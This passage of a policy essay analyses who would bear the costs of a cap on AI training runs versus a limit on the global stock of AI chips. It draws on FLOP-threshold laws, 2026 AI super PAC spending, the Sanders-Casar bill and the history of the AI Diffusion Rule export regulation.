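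In Cameron's version, the two limits look much more alike. Frontier developers, the largest chip makers and cloud companies are all organised, so either limit would face opponents who can afford lobbyists. Campaigners for AI safety have organisations too. Both limits become interest-group politics if those organisations are strong enough to reward and punish politicians, which is part of Cameron's test, and entrepreneurial politics if they are not.

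Which groups are organised can also change. When the Obama administration moved to extend overtime pay, the US Chamber of Commerce set up a new organisation to fight the rule. Cameron himself recommends "judo politics", his term for improving a proposal's chances by changing who is organised. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 angered many organised groups by closing dozens of tax loopholes at once, but it also lowered tax rates, which gained it supporters who could fight back.

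Wilson's question is still the better one to ask before a campaign begins, when nobody has lobbied on a proposal but its likely costs are roughly known. Cameron's becomes more useful once there is a bill and groups have taken sides. Neither limit has reached that stage, so Wilson's typology is a reasonable place to start, as long as nobody treats the first draft's distribution of costs as final.

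### Whether the typology predicts outcomes

Wilson's own book could not settle this. It covered nine regulatory programmes, from electricity prices to civil rights, and he admitted selecting them "by no particular plan". DeLong found the chapters too unsystematic to convince a reader not already inclined to agree.

Cameron ranks the four types by how often he thinks proposals succeed, though he says he has no hard data for the ranking. He puts client politics first and interest-group politics second, because in both the supporters are organised. Entrepreneurial and majoritarian politics come far behind. He guesses that entrepreneurial proposals do slightly better than majoritarian ones, but adds "who knows?" This comparison matters most for choosing between a run cap and a chip stock limit.

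The best-designed study he knows of does not fill the gap. Paul Burstein (2014) drew a random sample of the policy proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990, measured public opinion and advocacy on each, and followed what happened to them. Most failed, and no particular tactic predicted success well. But Burstein did not record which groups were organised on each side, so nobody can use his results to compare the four types. He also relied on public sources such as newspapers, which miss most private lobbying.

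Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) tested some related ideas more systematically in *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, which examined how the United Kingdom regulated radon gas in homes, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues in food and water, and benzene in the air. They asked whether the state did only the minimum needed where markets and lawsuits had failed to protect people. Only the rules on dogs came close to that pattern. Public opinion and the best-organised interest groups, whose influence the paper calls "client politics", both helped explain the other cases, and they sometimes pushed regulation in opposite directions.

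Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, in *The Government of Risk* (2001), extended the comparison to nine areas of British regulation, including road safety, the release of convicted paedophiles, and exposure to radon and benzene at work. For each area, they looked separately at how officials set standards, gathered information and changed people's behaviour (Regulatory Frontlines, *Brief book review*, 2019). They compared these with the type of risk, public attitudes and the organised interests involved. No single factor accounted for the differences. Because the study looked at areas that government was already regulating, it can't show how often each type of proposal becomes law.

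Its results are more informative about durability. According to the researchers' summary in the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation* (2001), public opinion had most influence on the setting of standards, but other forces could later cancel its effect. Strict European limits on pesticides in drinking water matched what the public wanted, but for years the government did not enforce them in England and Wales because it wanted to avoid the cost. Environmental groups and the public supported European air quality rules, but the transport lobby delayed them for years. Frontier developers could similarly leave a popular run cap unchallenged while working to postpone inspections.

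Rules that reach ordinary people can also fail when enforcing them is unpopular or looks ridiculous. British police officers briefly enforced the unpopular Dangerous Dogs Act, then went back to allowing every dog one free bite, partly to keep public support. Wilson found that officials in American agencies also worried about public reaction, and feared ridicule almost as much as disaster. The US workplace safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats than for any of its more important decisions. A chip stock limit that sent inspectors into university laboratories and small firms would give critics many more chances to find embarrassing cases than a run cap that applied to a handful of companies.

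## Who pays for a cap on training runs

A cap on training runs restricts only developers that want to exceed it. But those developers may respond by raising prices, buying less from suppliers or paying less to investors, so other people bear part of the cost. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence. If the cap is high, the noticeable costs fall mainly on a few companies and their owners.

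### From developers to users

Under a cap, a developer first loses a better model and the revenue it would have earned. Suppose a company plans to spend $2 billion on a training run and expects customers to pay $5 billion for the result. A cap that forbids the run costs the company $3 billion in expected profit, since the company keeps the $2 billion it would have spent.

A cap can cost a developer much less if it also binds the developer's rivals. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $2 billion on a training run, and each expects the run to bring in $5 billion, $4 billion of it from the other's customers. If both go ahead, those customers stay where they are, and each developer spends $2 billion to gain $1 billion of new business. A cap on both would leave each $1 billion better off. Yet neither would cancel its run alone, because it would lose $4 billion of business to the other.

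If all of the $5 billion came from people who had never paid for AI before, a cap on both developers would cost each of them the full $3 billion. A developer's attitude to a cap therefore depends partly on whether it expects larger models to bring in new customers or to move existing ones between developers.

Investors who bought shares in a developer because they expected it to build much better models would lose. Start-up owners could lose or gain. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model would wait longer for improvements, but the next model would be less likely to make its product unnecessary.

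Chip makers and cloud companies would sell less computing for the largest runs. Their loss would be limited, since developers could still buy chips for other work.

Users would find it hard to see what they lose under a run cap, because they can't compare the model they have with a better one that nobody built. If that model would have sped up medical research, some patients would also be harmed without ever learning of the delay. The total cost of a run cap could therefore be mostly diffuse, even though only a few companies have a reason to fight it. This makes the cap easier to pass, but it might not help the cap last. If foreign companies outside the cap released clearly better models, users would see what they were missing and know that the cap was to blame.

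### How many developers a cap would reach

By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from twelve developers. Seven were American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the others were France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold.

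Only two models on the list had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 had used about 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Epoch put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but called that figure speculative. A cap at 10²⁶ would have barred one or two companies from repeating training runs of a size they had already completed, and a cap at 10²⁵ would have barred about twelve. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ would also have restricted developers with far less money.

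A fixed cap also affects more developers as computing gets cheaper. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $112 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the larger run would cost $28 million after four years and $7 million after eight. The cap would then restrict companies that previously couldn't have afforded a run that large.

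Rising budgets have the same effect. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the compute in the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold each year, mostly because developers were roughly tripling their hardware spending each year. On that trend, about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure fell to 61 if investment levelled off and rose to 528 if AI proved very lucrative and many companies competed. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) started instead from the total stock of compute and forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵.

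These forecasts assume no cap, so they give a rough count of the runs that a cap would prevent. But the politics depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models. The twelve developers on Epoch's list had trained nearly three models each on average. At that ratio, 235 models would mean about 85 developers, but the number of developers would be much lower if the leaders train many more than three each, as they may. Better training methods would also lower it, because a company that only wanted to match today's best models would need fewer FLOP each year.

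Legislators could limit growth in the number of models covered by tying the threshold to the largest run. Epoch's central forecast for 2030 has only 11 models a year using more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. That approach works well for a reporting duty but not for a cap, because a ceiling that rises with the largest run no longer limits it. A legislature that wants a real limit has to keep the figure fixed or lower it, and accept that more companies will have a reason to oppose the cap. The original developers would still oppose it as much as before.

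### What happened to laws with FLOP thresholds

Several governments have imposed duties on developers whose models exceed a FLOP threshold, and developers' reactions are the closest available evidence of how they would respond to a cap. California's SB 1047, a bill from State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

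OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did many start-ups that had no prospect of training a model that large, some of them through a letter organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator. In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned new regulator, removed criminal penalties for false statements and restricted the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also supported the bill. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

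A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The new law kept the 10²⁶ threshold but not the audits or the shutdown requirement. Developers must report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model.

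The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators approved in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the highest fine to $3 million.

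The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. During the final negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for such models, but the rules survived. France had a developer to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 and heard that companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds and widen an exemption for open-source models. Mistral was far smaller than the American developers, so its case suggests that a government's hopes for a national company can give that company more influence than its size would explain.

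Developers and their allies rarely kept these laws from passing, but they had more success removing the parts that would have let a government stop a model. New York's ban on risky releases came closest to a run cap in its effect, and it was removed. This is a bad sign for a run cap, which consists entirely of such a prohibition and would have little left without it.

If developers fought a duty to hire auditors, they would very likely fight a ban on their next model, which would cost them far more. But Anthropic's acceptance of SB 53 is weak evidence that it would accept a cap. The leading developers already published safety plans, so the law mostly required them to keep doing so, while a cap would forbid training runs they planned to carry out.

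California's SB 1047 ran into opposition from companies it would never have covered. SB 53 then used a revenue threshold to confine its heaviest duties to companies that few voters would worry about. The legislators deliberately concentrated the cost, as Cameron's objection to Wilson would predict. They could do the same with a cap on training runs by setting it high, but this would allow larger runs.

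A number in a rule is also easy to change. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify models whose developers had to report to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that officials can easily renegotiate compute thresholds because the government has never defined the harm it wants to prevent. It also argues that large firms can absorb the costs of reporting and evaluation, while smaller labs often can't. A high cap on training runs would instead restrict the largest developers most, and small labs below it would lose nothing. The argument about renegotiation would still apply, because raising a cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would look like a technical correction even though it would allow runs ten times as large.

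Much of the bargaining over a cap would take place inside the agency that writes the rules for counting FLOP. Developers know more about their training runs than any official, which could let them influence the details. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Fewer shared the older concern that incumbents would seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

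*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of an information advantage than this would suggest. The study examined 2,664 substantial public comments to federal agencies on AI policy. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. However, the study measured citations, and a developer's most useful information about its own training runs is usually unpublished. Companies can also speak to officials privately, and other research has found that businesses' comments influence final rules more than those of most other groups.

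### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light federal regulation that would override state laws such as the RAISE Act.

The Leading the Future network's funding fits Olson's account of a group in which a few members pay for everyone. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election filings, counts $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs, about $75 million of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The network reported a total of over $140 million, according to Axios'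 *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that figure includes affiliated groups, at least one of which need not disclose its donors.

Most of the disclosed money came from investors, who would bear the cost of a run cap only indirectly. Some companies also fund their own campaigns. Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California and supports another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

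The other side also had a rich backer. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action (WYSU, 2026), a nonprofit that supports stronger safeguards and belongs to a network with three super PACs. Anthropic has barred the use of some of its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million. In June two Democratic operatives formed another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include union members and AI safety researchers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

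Supporters of regulation kept up with the industry in campaign spending and for a time exceeded it. By late June, groups that called for safety had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favoured fewer rules had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Olson's theory would not predict this from a public of millions with a shared interest in safety, but it is less surprising given that a single company, Anthropic, supplied much of the money. Anthropic's motives are disputed, and some critics suspect that it wants rules that would help its business.

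The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

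After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to close general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

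AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on House and Senate races. Their record looks better if one counts every race. By one tally before the November election, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. But a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

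Campaign money can buy influence even when it fails to win elections. A legislator in a safe seat may be grateful for a donation or worried about the next primary. White argues that much of the crypto industry's influence in Congress came from fear of its dominance, a fear that the election results have reduced. Still, the industry had influence for a while. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. The AI networks were campaigning over fairly light rules. A serious proposal to cap training runs would threaten much larger losses and would probably attract more money.

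### Whether developers would act together

The cost of a run cap would be concentrated on a few companies, but judging by the election spending, they are not on the same side. White told Michigan Public that the contest between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The companies also stand to gain different things from a particular ceiling.

A cap on training runs can protect the leading company or give its rivals a chance to catch up, depending on whether it is set just below or just above the leader's last run. Estimates from mid-2025 put the training compute for xAI's Grok-3 at more than four times 10²⁶ FLOP. If a government had then imposed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and let companies keep their existing models, no rival could legally have matched that run. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, rivals could have trained a model with twice as much compute as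 Grok-3, while xAI could not have gone much further ahead.

The advantage from either cap could be small, because more compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch estimated that Grok-3 had used about seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5, yet xAI and OpenAI remained close competitors. Under a cap, they would compete harder on training methods, data and the number of customers they could serve. A company with good researchers might accept a cap more readily than one whose main advantage was the size of its data centres.

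Developers have also called for some kind of slowdown. In September 2026, technology executives urged the United Nations to act on AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Smaller experiments continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

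As in the example of the two developers, Anthropic alone bears the cost of its delay, while any safety benefit reaches everyone, including its competitors. A company in that position has reason to keep the delay short, even if it sincerely wants the industry to slow down. A binding cap on all developers would remove the fear of losing customers to a rival that kept going.

Private agreements could achieve the same thing, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking American antitrust law. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders in favour of slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption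 so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The suit is unusual because users brought it, and Olson's theory predicts that users will stay unorganised. But a lawsuit needs only a few plaintiffs, so users can sue without first building a large organisation.

Antitrust law may also lead some developers to prefer a legal cap to an informal agreement. Courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and obeying a statute is safer than obeying a private agreement. That preference would not mean that developers support any particular cap. Roll Call reported that Representative Greg Casar has said some people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. An obvious reason is that such a pause would leave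 foreign competitors free to take American companies' customers.

### The Sanders-Casar bill and public opinion

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar, is a good example of entrepreneurial politics. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. These oligarchs are the kind of villain that Wilson expected reformers to look for.

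The timing also suited that approach. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, and was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The full proposal, which followed on 23 September, includes the ban and the pause. It would also require companies to submit plans to a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a model and to get its approval before releasing one publicly. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

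The bill would also ban systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. This is politically riskier than a FLOP threshold. A company can work out whether it will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and most would quickly see that the threshold wouldn't affect them. It is much harder to know whether a future model will count as deceptive, so companies well below the frontier might oppose the bill in case it applied to them.

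Even some natural allies have held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but said a "more measured approach is necessary". Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on AI agents. Members of Congress who want to respond to public concern can support this milder bill without antagonizing the developers.

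The Sanders-Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and neither chamber has passed it. If it is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins.

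Public opinion is more favourable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Those numbers make it easier for a politician to propose a run cap, but they don't measure support for one. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because of job losses or electricity prices, which a cap on the largest runs would do little about. Many people may also think this without caring enough to vote on it, just as most Americans who wanted stricter environmental rules never joined the Sierra Club. The "Data Center Darline" label suggests how a candidate can turn a general dislike of AI into an attack on a particular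 opponent, although Graham may have lost for other reasons in a good year for Democrats. The label referred to buildings that voters can see and worry about having nearby, whereas campaigners for a run cap would have to persuade voters to care about a calculation they can't see inside one of those buildings.

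## Who pays for a limit on the stock of chips

A limit on the stock of chips would affect any business that rents computing or buys software from a company that does, including businesses that train no large models and could ignore a cap on training runs. It would also reduce chip makers' sales and stop cloud companies from expanding, and some governments would lose data centres they were counting on.

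### From chip makers to cloud companies

A production limit would affect chip designers and factories first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the industry added about 13 million that year. If chips last four years, keeping the stock at 20 million would take only 5 million new ones a year, and sales of computing capacity would fall about 60 percent from their 2025 level.

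Much of that loss would fall on Nvidia. In early 2025 it had more than 80 percent of the market for graphics processing units, the type of chip most developers use for AI, according to Fortune (2025). A limit counted in H100-equivalents would also weaken Nvidia's main selling point, because designing a faster chip would not let it sell more computing power. TSMC and ASML would lose a smaller share of their business, because they also earn money from processors for phones and laptops.

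The hyperscalers would be the next to pay. These are the five largest data centre companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

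A limit at today's level would let the hyperscalers keep their chips but stop most of their growth. They have been increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year. The buildings and power supplies they have paid for would be worth much less without new chips. But the limit could also make their existing chips more valuable, so their losses are less certain than Nvidia's.

Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, have fewer chips to fall back on. One that had borrowed money for a new data centre might have to repay the loan without the income it expected from new chips. A newcomer could enter the business only by buying chips from a company that already had some.

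### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing power, owned or rented, five leading developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, about 0.6 million.

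These figures add up to 6.1 million, but they are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. It's also unclear how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it took six months, only 12 million were running, and the five used about half. Epoch had concluded in May that the five probably used less than half of the world's total.

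The rest went to smaller developers, to the systems that choose posts and adverts on social media, and to work on images, sound, biology and robotics. A high cap on training runs would affect almost none of this.

Under a limit on the chip stock, the frontier developers could keep growing for a while by outbidding everyone else. OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2024 and again in 2025. If it did so once more while the stock stayed at 20 million H100-equivalents, it would need about 7 million, and other users would have to give up 5.2 million, a quarter of the world total. In its first years, the limit could take more computing from other users than from the developers it was meant to restrain. The developers would still pay much higher rents and would eventually run out of other users to outbid.

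### How higher rents pass the cost on

Cloud companies usually charge for chips by the hour. If the number of chips can't grow, the price rises until enough renters give up or use less. The size of the rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which demand falls when the price goes up by one percent. Call the elasticity e, the computing that renters would want at the old price D, and the fixed supply S. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, then:

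new price / old price = (D/S)^(1/e)

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and, at that price, renters want three times as much computing as exists. Demand would reach that level within a year if it grew as fast as the stock did in 2025. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the price triples to $6. If it is 0.5, the price rises ninefold to $18. Nobody knows the real elasticity for a shortage this large. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, while companies were still adding chips quickly. Epoch suspects that growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the cause.

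Such a rise would directly reduce the computing time researchers could buy. A university laboratory with $100,000 could rent an H100 for 50,000 hours at $2 an hour but for fewer than 17,000 at $6, and research grants seldom rise with the price of chips. Much research depends on this hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of AI chips in open research and projects 49,339 for 2026, 10.7 percent more than the year before. The count doesn't show how much computing each project used.

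Ordinary businesses would mostly pay through their suppliers. Suppose an accounting firm spends $10,000 a year on AI software, of which the supplier spends $4,000 on computing. If computing rents triple and the supplier passes on the whole increase, the firm's bill rises to $18,000. The owner might well blame the supplier before thinking of a law about chips. As with the small firms in the earlier $40 billion example, the extra $8,000 is too little to justify paying for a lobbying campaign.

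Other users would lose out without being charged more. OpenAI has around a billion users and uses about half its computing to serve them. If computing became scarce, the company could give people on free plans a weaker model or let them ask fewer questions. Customers with long contracts might not notice any change until they renewed.

The costs of a chip stock limit are therefore both diffuse and concentrated. Millions of users and businesses would each lose a little, but Nvidia, the hyperscalers and the frontier developers would each have enough at stake to pay for lobbyists. The limit would face the same organised opponents as a run cap, plus many of these users and businesses. Because some of its costs are concentrated, it fits poorly in Wilson's majoritarian category, where both costs and benefits are diffuse.

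### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation, is the closest any government has come to limiting the stock of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule would have capped how many chips most other countries could import, but it put no limit on chips in the United States.

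It sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose own companies could buy as many chips as they wanted after some paperwork. The bottom tier was China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and BIS would normally have refused sales to them. All other countries were in the middle tier and faced limits on how many chips they could buy. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members made the top tier.

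BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The middle-tier limits in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) work out as follows.

| Who receives the chips | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
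| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country that had given the US government security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The country cap was the same for India as for Malta. It was 50,000 H100s over three years, or about 0.25% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would have refused further licences.

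Approved companies had much larger allocations, which didn't count toward a country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a broader approval with no fixed number of chips. They could put up to 25 percent of their computing in middle-tier countries, with at most 7 percent in any one country, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

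Seven percent of Google's chips would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's figure, seven times the standard cap for a country. Poland could therefore have hosted a great deal of computing if it had accepted that trusted foreign companies would own most of it.

The Biden administration wanted to keep advanced AI away from governments that might use it for cyberattacks or mass surveillance. It also wanted to keep the industry from moving abroad and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails" (White House, 2025). The rule was not meant to slow AI development as a whole, so reactions to it are only partial evidence of how people would react to a limit on the stock of chips.

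### Who fought the rule

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before BIS issued it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, also objected.

Nvidia was unusually blunt in its public campaign against the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" and said the company looked forward to a return to the first Trump administration's policies. Nvidia's statement described AI as part of every new application and said government had wisely stayed out of the market for mainstream computers. Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* reported that Finkle also warned the rule could derail growth worldwide. Nvidia perhaps had the largest stake, but its argument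 focused on the diffuse costs to others. This suggests that a chip maker would fight a true limit on the stock of chips by speaking for ordinary businesses, which then wouldn't need to organise themselves.

Microsoft asked for less in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. It accepted strict security conditions for trusted data centres and even wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources for enforcement, but it objected to the caps on friendly countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India and Israel. A company as large as Microsoft could meet the security conditions more easily than most of its competitors, but the caps would have stopped it from building where it wanted to.

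Middle-tier governments complained too. Switzerland and Poland had considered themselves close partners of the United States, but they faced a limit that Germany and France did not.

The rule's main defenders were the officials who had written it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would protect national security without stifling innovation. Anthropic, a frontier developer that uses Nvidia's chips, also supported the rule, which Nvidia opposed. In April 2025, Anthropic asked the government to reduce the number of chips that buyers could import without a licence.

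### Why it did not last

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to its preamble, the delay would let them study the rule and comment on it first. The delay also let the next administration drop the rule before any company had changed what it was doing. On 13 May the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", said it would be rescinded, and told officials not to enforce it.

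The department did not repeal the rule that day. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, issued a decision at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, so the caps on chip exports stayed in American regulations, unenforced, for 18 months.

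Lobbying alone can't explain this, because the same companies, with much the same stakes, failed in January and got what they wanted in May. The obvious difference was a new president, and new presidents often discard rules their predecessors issued in their last days in office.

That explanation isn't complete either. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office but left the Diffusion Rule in place for nearly four months. His administration also tightened the controls on sales to China that spring, so it didn't oppose chip restrictions in general.

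Diplomacy may explain why the Commerce Department made its announcement on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both middle-tier countries, obtained American chips in deals in which they agreed to invest in the United States, according to Reuters reporter Freifeld. Granting chips country by country gives a president bargaining power, and a published cap would have removed much of it.

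Another explanation is that the rule, at nearly 49,000 words, was too complicated, and the Commerce Department promised to replace it with a much simpler one. But many of the complications were there to reduce the number of people the rule would hurt. BIS exempted small orders, doubled the caps for cooperative governments and gave trusted companies their own allocations. A short rule with the same country caps and no exceptions would have been easier to read but would probably have drawn more opposition.

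The most likely account combines these. The election made it possible to drop the rule, and the companies and foreign governments gave the new administration reasons to do so. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also says the reversal came amid protests from industry and American allies. The rule was also easier to drop because an agency had issued it, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

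The episode is much less informative about ordinary American businesses. The caps would not have raised their costs and might have left more chips for American buyers. The rule failed without any opposition from the millions of domestic users who would also have to pay for a true limit on the stock of chips.

### The replacement and the current rules

The simpler replacement was never issued. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Freifeld reported that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, the department considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The department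 withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after other agencies received it. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration.

The draft would have made some foreign countries pay for access to chips, while Biden's rule would have capped most of them at a fixed number of chips. Even an administration that liked such bargains couldn't agree on a general rule for them, and it kept negotiating deals one at a time.

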